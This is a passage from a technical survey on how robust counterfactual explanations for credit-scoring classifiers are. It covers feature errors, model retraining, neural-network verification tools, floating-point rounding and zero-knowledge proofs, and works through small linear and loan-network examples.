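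A less direct approach is to look for a change that would get the applicant approved with high confidence. In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, from June 2026, the applicant names a probability of approval, such as 85%, and a program called TRUST looks for the smallest change that brings the applicant's probability within ten percentage points of it. The classifier is a probabilistic Tsetlin machine, which decides by a vote among logical rules.

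One of its rules, learned from data on survival after breast cancer surgery, favours survival if the patient is at most 73 and has at most four affected lymph nodes. For a patient with nine affected nodes, the counterfactual with a 50% target has four and the one with an 85% target has two. Both satisfy the rule. But the rules are partly random, and the limit has about a 22.5% chance of tightening from four nodes to three, in which case only the counterfactual with two nodes still satisfies it. This explains the prediction's stability, though a patient can't choose to have fewer affected nodes.

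The researchers tested ten cases in each of four datasets. They measured robustness as the share of 50 copies that kept the desired classification after small Gaussian errors (standard deviation 0.01) were added. On a synthetic dataset with two features, raising the target from 50% to 85% increased this share from 35% to 100% and the distance from 0.304 to 0.372. On the Iris flower data, the share rose from 22% to 93% and the distance from 0.366 to 0.507.

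On the surgery data, the 85% target led to a smaller change than the 50% target (0.099 compared with 0.277). The counterfactuals for the 50% target had an average confidence of 88%, far above the target. Either the search failed or the model's confidence jumps past 50%, and in both cases these figures don't show how much larger a change must be to reach higher confidence. The comparison with two older methods is also hard to interpret, because those methods explained a neural network and TRUST explained a Tsetlin machine.

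This method only measures robustness, though the paper describes it as robustness by construction. If none of 50 copies fails for a given counterfactual, the failure rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. This gives no information about the worst case, and high confidence doesn't imply a large radius.

### When no robust advice exists

All these searches can find nothing, since robust recourse may exist for nobody even if ordinary recourse exists for everyone. Suppose a classifier approves only incomes between £60,000 and £61,000. Every applicant can aim for £60,500, but no target can tolerate an error of more than £500, so none is robust at δ = 0.01, which is £1,000.

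Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also prove when robust advice must exist. If people can change every feature and causal influences between features are linear, robust advice exists for everyone as long as the classifier approves at least one person and everyone in the uncertainty set around them. The bank can advise all other applicants to match that person. If the classifier is also linear, one feature that people can raise without limit, such as income, is usually enough, because a large enough increase makes up for any shortfall in the other features.

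These conditions concern the classifier, so the bank can make robust advice easier to find by training a different classifier. The researchers ask who should carry the burden. Robust advice requires more effort from the applicant, while a classifier that reduces this effort may be less accurate for the bank.

### Training the model for robust advice

Their training method adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first grows with the largest gap between the model and its straight-line approximation in a small region around each training case. It discourages kinks like the penalty on incomes above £70,000. The second grows with the model's sensitivity to features that people can't change, because applicants have to build up a reserve against shifts in those features, as in the age example.

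Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained classifiers on the five datasets from their attack experiments and looked for advice that would withstand shifts of 0.1 standard deviations. Compared with ordinary training, training with the penalties increased the share of people for whom they found robust advice by up to 100%, and the advice generally required similar or smaller changes. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two datasets and didn't fall on the other three. Training only on features that people can change also helped, but those classifiers often predicted poorly. An earlier method by Ross and others, which makes a classifier more sensitive to actionable features, produced advice that required only small changes but was generally less effective at making robust advice available.

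In this experiment, the robust advice for linear classifiers is provably robust. For networks, the gradient method produced the advice, so "robust" means only that it survived the method's own search for a worst case. The penalties don't guarantee that any particular explanation is robust.

*Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, goes further by running a gradient search for counterfactuals in each round of training. It compares the finished counterfactuals with real cases from the desired class and penalises the network if they look different. It treats those that have not yet reached the desired class as attacks that the network must learn to classify correctly. It can also protect features such as age by making the network less sensitive to them.

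In the experiments, this reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90%. When some features were protected, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual was 19% smaller on average. The networks also withstood attacks better than conventionally trained ones, though this is an experimental finding without a proof. The theory in the work concerns the protected features.

That resistance is also a property of the classifier's decisions on ordinary inputs. By the fragility theorem, the advice that requires the smallest change can still have a radius of 0, even when the network is counterfactually trained. Better training may reduce the extra change needed for a margin, but the bank still has to require a margin when it searches for advice, and it needs a verifier or an exact solver to prove the margin.

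## Does the proof still hold after the model is retrained?

A certificate covers one fixed model. If the applicant needs a year to reach the advised income, the bank may well have retrained its classifier by the time she reapplies. The new model may still approve her, but the old proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Room for the features and room for the weights

In the linear example, the score is 3 · income + savings − 2. The advice (0.58, 0.46) has a score of 0.2 and a robustness radius of 0.05. Now keep the advice fixed and suppose that retraining can change each of the model's three numbers, 3, 1 and −2, by up to η. In the worst case all three fall. The income term then loses 0.58η, the savings term loses 0.46η and the constant loses η, so the score falls by 2.04η. The bank still approves if η is at most 0.2/2.04, or about 0.098. For any linear model:

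largest safe change to the model = score / (|x′₁| + … + |x′ₙ| + 1)

The robustness radius is the score divided by the sum of the weights, whereas this limit on model changes depends on the feature values. The advice (0.70, 0.10) and the advice (0.50, 0.70) also have scores of 0.2, so both have a radius of 0.05. But the limit is 0.111 for the first and only 0.091 for the second, because the second has feature values that add up to more.

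The limit also depends on the scale of the weights. A model with the numbers 30, 10 and −20 makes the same decision as the original for every applicant. The radius of the advice is still 0.05, but the safe change to the model is now 0.98. A bank can't tell whether a limit is large enough until it knows how much retraining usually changes its model's weights.

Maragno and colleagues concluded that protection against one kind of change doesn't imply protection against the other. Their example is a classifier that ignores one of its two features. In a loan version, the bank looks only at savings, and the score is savings − 0.5. An applicant with an income of 0.8 is advised to save 0.55, which has a radius of 0.05. If the retrained model gives income a weight of −0.1, her score becomes 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the bank refuses her. The radius didn't account for this because income had no effect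 on the old score.

The printed example has an error, because the values given make the new score positive. Making the ignored feature four times as large corrects this. The example also covers only one direction. The rescaled linear model covers the other, because its advice tolerates model changes of 0.98 but feature changes of only 0.05.

### Intervals in place of weights

Verification can also prove that an explanation withstands changes to the model. *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) introduced a property called Δ-robustness for this purpose, and *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) extended the work.

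Here Δ is the set of possible new models, meaning every model with the same architecture whose weights and biases each differ from the current ones by at most η. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if every model in the set approves it. A strict version also requires every model in the set to reject the original application, since otherwise the new model might have approved the applicant without any change. In the linear example, the original application at (0.40, 0.40) can score at most −0.4 + 1.8η. This is still negative at η = 0.098, so the advice also meets the strict version.

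A verifier checks δ-robustness by fixing the weights and letting the features vary. For Δ-robustness, it fixes the features instead and replaces each weight w with the interval from w − η to w + η. Jiang and colleagues call the result an interval abstraction. Its output is a range of scores, and the counterfactual passes only if the whole range is at or above 0.

Take the small loan network that penalises incomes above £70,000, and the advice (0.7, 0.6). Each hidden unit has two weights and a bias, so its value can shift by up to (0.7 + 0.6 + 1)η = 2.3η. The unit h₁ is therefore at least 0.3 − 2.3η, and h₂ is at most 2.3η. The output weights and the final constant can change as well:

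score ≥ (1 − η)(0.3 − 2.3η) − (3 + η)(2.3η) − 0.1 − η = 0.2 − 10.5η

The advice is Δ-robust for η up to about 0.019. This bound is exact, unlike the interval bound for changed features, because each unit has its own weights, so a single model can have both the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂.

In a deeper network, several units depend on the same earlier unit, so simple interval arithmetic again gives loose bounds. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program, like the one for changed features, to find the lowest score over all models in the set.

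### What the certificates cost

Jiang and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. They split each dataset in half, trained small networks on one half and treated the other half as data that arrives later. The networks had two hidden layers with 6 to 20 units each.

They chose η in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the network on a tenth of the new data and measured the largest change in any weight or bias, which averaged 0.091 on the credit data and about 0.04 on HELOC. In the second, they raised η until the resulting explanations stayed valid for every retrained model in a validation test, which gave 0.02 on both datasets.

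They then generated counterfactuals in five rounds of 20 applicants and ran them through 15 new networks. Some of these networks were trained on all the data, some were trained on the original data with 1% removed, and some were fine-tuned versions of the original network. The table shows how many of the decisions were still approvals and the average size of the recommended change. For the certified rows, the program repeated the search for the nearest counterfactual at increasing distances until one passed the Δ-robustness test.

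| Method | Credit: still approved | Credit: distance | HELOC: still approved | HELOC: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 63.3% | 0.016 | 22% | 0.014 |
| ROAR | 99.3% | 0.199 | 100% | 0.454 |
| Certified for η = 0.02 | 100% | 0.022 | 100% | 0.031 |
| Certified for the larger η | 100% | 0.032 | 100% | 0.049 |

None of the nearest counterfactuals was Δ-robust, even at η = 0.02. The certified counterfactuals required 1.4 to 3.5 times as much change to the input as the nearest ones, but at most a sixth as much as ROAR's.

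A second method, RNCE, searches the training data for the nearest case that passes the test. It always finds one if any training case passes, and the profiles it recommends resemble those of real applicants. For the larger η, its recommended changes were about three times as large as those of the first method. For 20 applicants, it took 163 seconds on the credit data and 671 seconds on HELOC, compared with 3 and 19 seconds for the first method.

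The perfect survival rates at η = 0.02 don't follow from the proof. On the credit data, fine-tuning moved some weights by about 0.09, well outside the certified set, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that retraining from scratch can move them by any amount. They chose 0.02 because explanations certified at that level survived similar retraining in the validation test. At this level, the certificate works as a safety margin chosen by testing, and a bank that retrained differently would have to choose it again.

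### Sampling the possible models

*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes the exact problem as NP-complete. Strictly, finding a model in the set for which the counterfactual fails is NP-complete, while proving that there is none is coNP-complete, as it is for changes to the features. The hardness proof again translates 3SAT into a network, but the weights now represent the choice between true and false, instead of the inputs.

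The sampling method APΔS draws random models from the set and checks whether each one approves the counterfactual. If 1,378 random models all approve it, the bank can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the models in the set do. The calculation is the same as for random changes to the features, and the method also works for networks that a mixed-integer program can't represent.

A guarantee that covers 99.5% of the possible models is weaker than a proof that covers all of them. In the linear example, the advice works for 99.5% of the models for η up to about 0.122, but for all of them only up to 0.098. The gap can be much wider in a network with thousands of weights, because random changes mostly cancel out. Retraining also fits the model to new data rather than picking one at random from the set, and the new data may push many weights in the same harmful direction.

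*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) also gives a probabilistic guarantee. The method uses a Bayesian model, which estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, and accepts a counterfactual only if the predicted probability of approval is high and varies little.

### Which new models should count?

Some researchers allow the new model's weights to change by any amount, provided that its output for a given input stays the same on average and varies little. Marzari and colleagues prove that neither this set of models nor the set defined by limiting weight changes contains the other, so a guarantee for one set may fail for the other.

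*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* criticises both definitions. Limiting the weights usually lets in bad models that no bank would deploy, so applicants have to do extra work to guard against them. Limiting the variation in the output leaves out some good models. The alternative is to include every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, a collection known as the Rashomon set.

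Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the current weights. It is long in directions where the weights can change without much loss of fit, and short where a small change does damage. For a linear model, the lowest score over the ellipsoid has a formula:

lowest score = score − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

Here ε is the loss of fit that the bank would accept, and H is a matrix that describes how quickly the fit worsens in each direction. The method needs no solver, and Turbal and colleagues report that it runs between ten and a thousand times faster than competing methods. For neural networks, they vary only the weights of the last layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover a retrained network whose earlier layers have changed.

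If the bank already has a list of candidate models, it can look for a counterfactual that all of them approve. Leofante and colleagues showed that ordinary explanations often fail this test. With five equally accurate networks trained on German Credit, 79.2% of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues were valid on all five, but only 19.6% of those from another common method were. They then joined the networks into one larger network whose output shows whether every member approves, so that existing verification tools can search for an input that all of them approve. This search is NP-complete, but on small networks it always succeeded in their tests, and it took about 12 seconds per explanation for 50 models. Kostrzewa et al. let the user choose what share of the models must agree. Neither method guarantees that a model the bank trains next year will approve the counterfactual.

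### Eight kinds of change

*Robust to Which Model Change?*, from September 2026, ran the same tests on six robust methods and two ordinary ones. Earlier evaluations had used different changed models, so readers can't tell from the published scores which method is more robust. For example, ROAR's developers retrained their models on data from other periods or places, while Marzari and colleagues used one model retrained with extra data.

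The comparison used HELOC and three datasets on breast cancer, diabetes and wine quality, with five networks for each. The researchers made 200 changed versions of every network, 25 of each kind:

- new random starting weights
- resampled training data
- deleted training data
- added training data
- flipped labels
- different training settings
- a different architecture
- small random changes to the weights

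Each method produced one counterfactual per rejected case, and the researchers tested it on all 200 versions, none of which had been used to generate or tune the counterfactuals.

Small changes to the weights altered 0.95% of the predictions on test data, compared with 4.92% for resampled data and 4.57% for new starting weights. A certificate for bounded weight changes therefore covers the kind of update that alters the fewest predictions. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the approvals for APΔS counterfactuals held after small weight changes, but only 11% held with new starting weights and 16% with a new architecture.

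The next table averages over all eight kinds of change and counts only counterfactuals that were valid to begin with.

| Method | Breast cancer: still approved | HELOC: still approved | HELOC: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest approved training case | 94.8% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.948 |
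| RobX | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.959 |

RNCE did well, but its certificates covered weight changes of only 0.005, so the proof can't explain its results under full retraining. The researchers warn that another way of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. Part of RNCE's success probably comes from using real training cases. On HELOC, though, choosing only cases that pass the test raised the survival rate by 16 percentage points compared with choosing the nearest approved case, and increased the distance by about 10%.

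RobX was the most reliable method, but it doesn't prove that a counterfactual will survive changes to the model. It adds random noise to a candidate's features and checks that the current model still approves with high and steady confidence. Stability under changed features went along with stability under retraining, although Maragno and colleagues showed that one doesn't imply the other. This is probably because a point deep inside the approved region can stay there when either its features or the model changes slightly.

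Enlarging the certified set to cover independently trained networks did not solve the problem. The researchers measured distances between 0.62 and 0.96 between the weights of such networks, and with limits that large, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the applicants they tried. Independently trained networks can differ greatly in their weights and still make similar decisions. In the small loan network, swapping the two hidden units along with their output weights changes no decision, but it moves both output weights by 4.

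Robustness scores can also hide advice that never worked. On the wine data, a version of ROAR had a survival rate of 93.1%, but only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid before the model changed. So only 67.8% of requests led to advice that worked both before and after the change.

A bank's choice of method depends on how it updates its model. If it only fine-tunes, it can measure how far the weights move and ask for a certificate that covers that distance. If it retrains from scratch, it learns more by checking whether a counterfactual stays valid across a sample of retrained models than from a certificate for small weight changes. The comparison covered only small networks and numerical data, so a bank would need to repeat it on its own model.

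The bank can also take on some of the burden. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* proposes that when several new models are about equally good, the bank should consider how many of its earlier recommendations would still lead to approval under each one. To check this, it only has to run the old recommendations through each model.

### Changes to the model and the counterfactual together

An applicant may slightly miss the target in her explanation and also face a retrained model. No published method appears to certify an explanation against both at once. In their July 2026 survey, Vidal and Ferry treat the two problems as separate lines of research.

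Two separate certificates don't add up to a joint one, because both rely on the same margin. In the linear example, if the features can fall by δ while the model's numbers fall by η, the lowest score is:

0.2 − 4δ − 2.04η + 2δη

The advice withstands either δ = 0.05 or η = 0.098 alone. With both together, the score is about −0.19 and the bank refuses. With half of each, the score is just above 0.

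The mixed-integer program of Jiang and colleagues could probably be extended to cover changes to both the weights and the features. It has a variable for each feature, which it fixes at the advised value. If the features are scaled so that none is negative, the program could let them vary within the box while the weights vary within their intervals. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the features only while the weights stay fixed, which is the check that Leofante and Lomuscio already run. Varying both together would leave more ReLUs undecided, so the search would take longer, and fewer explanations would pass.

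## What does a proof of robustness leave uncovered?

A certificate covers only a specified set of changes, for the model that the verifier checked. Even a bank that never retrains its model has to decide which changes to include, and some failures are unrelated to that choice.

### Income and children on one scale

A single δ applies to every scaled feature. Suppose the bank's model also uses the number of children, which ranges from 0 to 5 and is scaled to between 0 and 1, so one child counts as 0.2. A certificate for δ = 0.05 covers changes of up to £5,000 in the applicant's income, but not the birth of a child while she is saving. To cover one more child, the bank would need δ = 0.2, which also allows her income to vary by £20,000, and very little advice would pass verification.

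The box also contains applications that nobody could submit, such as one listing 1.3 children. If the verifier finds a refusal there, it reports the explanation as fragile.

Giving each feature its own tolerance solves the first problem. A verifier takes a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so the sides of the box can have different lengths. For a linear model, the advice is safe if its score is at least the sum of each feature's tolerance times the absolute value of its weight. In the linear example, the advice (0.58, 0.46) has a score of 0.2 and withstands errors of 0.05 in both features. It also withstands errors of 0.02 in income and 0.14 in savings, because 3 · 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.2. An applicant with a fixed salary and unpredictable expenses would probably prefer the second guarantee, which allows errors of up to £2,000 in income and £7,000 in savings.

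The tolerances can come from data. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test using networks that screen questions to chatbots. Its designers reworded each question without changing its meaning, converted every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. A bank could similarly record how far earlier applicants ended up from their targets and draw the box around those errors.

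Categories such as employment type need a different kind of set. Programs usually give each category its own input, which is 1 for the applicant's category and 0 for the others. If δ is below 1, the box contains no real change of category, only mixtures such as "5% self-employed". It makes more sense to list the plausible category changes and check a separate box of numerical changes for each combination. Three types of employment and two types of housing give six boxes, and the advice is robust if the verifier proves all six. The competition's format already allows one query to cover several boxes, but each additional categorical feature multiplies the number of boxes.

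### When one feature moves another

An error in income may cause an error in savings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore replace the box with a causal neighbourhood. They shift each feature by a small amount and then adjust the features that causally depend on it. In their example, savings equal income plus a background term. If income shifts by a and savings by b, income ends up off by a and savings by a + b. The resulting set is slanted towards cases where both features rise or both fall, since people seldom save more when they earn less.

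If the same relationship holds between the scaled features in the linear example, the worst case lowers income by δ and savings by 2δ, so the score falls by 3δ + 2δ = 5δ. The radius of the advice (0.58, 0.46) shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04.

In the small loan network that penalises incomes above £70,000, the advice (0.7, 0.6) has the same radius, 0.0667, under the ordinary box and the causal neighbourhood, but the counterexamples differ. At δ = 0.07, the box contains a refused application with an income of £77,000 and savings of £26,500. The causal neighbourhood excludes this application because income rises while savings fall. It includes a refused application with an income of £63,000 and savings of £23,000, which is outside the box.

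Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shift the person's original features. Using the same set of shifts around a counterfactual assumes that her income still affects her savings while she carries out the advice. The set also suits honest changes in her finances better than attacks, since a forger can raise the income figure and lower the savings figure at the same time. A bank that worries about both honest changes and forgery would have to check this set and one that allows such combinations.

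A causal neighbourhood also depends on a causal model, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume is known or can be estimated from data. They further assume that the background terms are independent. An illness that reduces both income and savings would violate this assumption if the model left it out.

If the causal relationships are linear, the neighbourhood has flat sides, so a verifier can describe it with linear constraints. Curved relationships are harder, but the bank could place the causal equations in front of the classifier as extra layers and let the verifier vary the initial shifts. The competition has a test with a similar structure. One network distorts an image of a digit according to a few numbers, a second network classifies the result, and the verifier varies only those numbers.

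### Alterations of any size

A dishonest broker has no reason to keep changes to the bank's advice within δ. If the bank advises an income of £58,000 and the broker changes it to £48,000, an applicant who meets the false target and has the advised savings gets a score of −0.1. A larger δ doesn't solve this, because the broker can always exceed it.

A digital signature lets an applicant check whether a broker has altered the bank's advice. The bank uses a secret key to compute a short code from the exact text of the advice. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if a single figure has changed. The applicant has to run the check, and she must get the public key from the bank, not from the broker. The robustness certificate then only needs to cover later changes, such as a pay rise that turns out smaller than planned. The signature doesn't protect her second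 application, where the broker could still alter her salary. For that, the bank would need figures that she or her employer had signed.

A signature shows who issued the advice, but a bank could sign advice that its model never produced. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets customers check explanations while the bank keeps its weights secret. The bank publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each customer, it then sends the decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that the declared method produced the explanation from the committed weights, and it reveals nothing else about them. The bank therefore can't make decisions with one model and explain them with another.

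ExpProof explains decisions with LIME, which fits a simpler model to random points around the input. A dishonest bank could choose points that suit it, so the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and a fixed function generates the points from the sum. To save time, the proof checks that the fitted model is optimal instead of repeating the fitting. In tests with neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

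For counterfactuals, a proof of validity should be simpler, because it only involves running the model on one input. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of proving that a prediction equals the committed model's output for a declared input. Such a proof could show that the model approves £58,000 with savings of £23,000, but not that it also approves £57,000. It also wouldn't show that the model is fair, because a bank that commits to a biased classifier and explains it correctly would pass every check.

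### How large a network can be

Ladner and colleagues compared thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 queries, most with a time limit of two minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding violations for 1,182. It combines linear relaxations with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor indicator of how hard a network is to verify. Some queries for the largest network, an image classifier, changed only one pixel. The two vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image classifier, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their designers had kept them small to make verification feasible.

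The credit models in the experiments described earlier are near the small end of this range. The chatbot-screening networks, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, are probably a fair comparison, and each query on them had a time limit of 20 seconds. Many queries don't need a complete verifier. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack and then tries linear relaxations without splitting, settled 46% of the main track.

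The best verification tools can still fail on large networks. Before the competition, the designer of one test ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries, and the share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

De Palma and colleagues also worked with large networks, with up to about 230,000 ReLUs. Their program, FaVeX, looks for the features that fix a decision. It uses a verifier to check whether the decision can change as more and more features are allowed to vary. Because each query resembles the previous one, FaVeX reuses the pieces the verifier has already split the problem into. It also starts its search for a failing point from the closest one found so far and varies only the newly added features. FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as earlier algorithms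 on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times as fast on networks with 100.

On the largest network, explanations that list timed-out features separately took an average of 74 minutes for an image of a digit and 109 minutes for a small colour photograph, though each average covers only three images. With the older definition, the same digit images took about four hours and the photographs about seven, and the program never found an input that changed the decision.

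These times don't apply to perturbed counterfactuals. FaVeX analyzes the original input and may need hundreds of queries for one explanation. Certifying a counterfactual takes one query, and a binary search for its radius takes perhaps a dozen. Each query around a counterfactual may be harder, though, because the point is often close to the decision boundary. Reusing pieces could plausibly speed up the binary search as well, since successive boxes differ only in size.

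### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier's correct result for the exact network can be false for the network in use (*No Soundness in the Real World*). They also built networks that misled every verifier they tested.

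In a simplified version of the trick, a dishonest developer adds a unit u that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, then adds 1,000 · (u − 1) to the bank's score. In exact arithmetic, u is 1 and the extra term is 0, so the verifier certifies the advice. On a machine that uses single precision, u is 0 and every score falls by 1,000, so the bank refuses everyone.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the precision of the machine or the order in which it adds numbers. On parallel hardware, this order can vary from one run to the next. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

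Szász and colleagues describe two earlier attacks from 2021. Zombori and others exploited numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver, and Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Researchers designed the failure in all these cases, so the cases show what a dishonest developer could do, but not how often certificates fail when the developer is honest.

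Rounding can also break a property without any attack. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of the ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. So even if a proof in exact arithmetic shows that more income never lowers the score, the program the bank runs could still lower it by a tiny amount.

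Rounding also complicates the competition, because an input near the boundary may fail on one machine and not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a tool gets full points for a failing input if the reference program's output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001. But the organisers don't use such a borderline case to declare another tool's proof wrong.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT (fourth in the main track), 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. The count includes claimed violations without a valid example, so it overstates the number of false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, isn't on the list of incorrect results, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

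A bank can guard against ordinary rounding by requiring a score slightly above 0 throughout the box, as long as this margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. The margin wouldn't stop a hidden unit like the one above. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error by keeping a set number of decimal places. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates for networks that round. To catch bugs, a verifier can write out its proof for a separate program to check. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

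### Who can run the proof

A complete verifier needs the model's weights, which applicants don't have. An applicant could submit altered applications and see which ones the bank approves, but each one tests a single point. SobolBox, a competition entry, also relies only on a network's outputs, and its developer describes its "no violation" findings as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong. An applicant could also use counterfactuals to build a copy of the model, as Dissanayake and Dutta showed, but a proof about the copy might not hold for the original.

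Banks have reasons to keep the weights secret. Yadav and colleagues mention intellectual property and legal concerns, and note that an applicant could use a truthful explanation to prove discrimination in court. A regulator or an independent auditor could run the verifier under a confidentiality agreement, but applicants would then have to trust the auditor.

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for that trust. One version of ExpProof uses a stability radius, the largest distance from an input within which the model's prediction stays the same. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a model's developer could prove this radius in advance without revealing the weights, citing their earlier work on such proofs for neural networks. A counterfactual's stability radius is the same as its robustness radius if both use the same measure of distance. So a bank could in principle prove to an applicant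 that its advice is δ-robust while keeping the model secret. The proof would presumably have to cover every piece of a branch-and-bound search, so it could take much longer to produce than ExpProof's proofs for LIME.

### Changing the decision without changing the prospects

Suppose the bank's model has learned that people with addresses in wealthy areas tend to repay loans. A counterfactual explanation might then advise an applicant to get a post-office box in such an area (an example originally from König and others). A verifier could certify that this advice is robust by a wide margin, and the bank would approve the loan, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay it.

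In *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024) look for advice that improves the real outcome. They distinguish two ways advice can fail to do this. The changed feature may have no causal effect on repayment, as in the post-office example, or the change may exploit an error in the classifier, as an adversarial example does, even if the feature matters. They also let the user set a goal, such as an 80% chance of repayment, because an ordinary counterfactual may stop at 51%.

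To detect changes that exploit a model's errors, one method trains a second classifier on pairs of real cases to estimate the probability that both cases belong to the same class. This classifier is called a verifier, although it proves nothing. Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's chance of repayment at 20% before the suggested change and 80% after it. If both estimates are right and the outcomes are independent, the two versions of the applicant have the same outcome with probability 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.32. If the second classifier estimates this probability at 0.9, the two models disagree strongly, and the method rejects the advice.

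The next table shows the share of people in the German Credit data for whom each method found a change that came close enough to the goal, before and after the check. The budget was 7,000 Deutsche Marks per person.

| Method | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Friedbaum and colleagues | 100% | 85% |
| Search by Wachter and colleagues | 81% | 58% |
| DiCE | 77% | 58% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 31% | 0% |

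The check removed every change found by the attack and more than a quarter of those found by the method of Wachter and colleagues. Some of the rejected changes may have been good, because Friedbaum and colleagues set the threshold to accept a 10% risk of rejecting a change that works. That risk could account for much of the drop from 100% to 85% for their own method.

The check compares two models trained on the same records, so it can miss errors both have learned. An attacker who knows the second classifier could also look for changes that fool both. Nobody in the experiment followed the advice, so these figures are not evidence about actual repayment.

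Requiring δ-robustness removes mistaken approvals in regions too narrow to contain the whole box. But a model can also be wrong over a wide region, as with the post-office box. A bank could get more direct evidence by comparing the repayment records of people who qualified by following its advice with those of similar borrowers who qualified without it.
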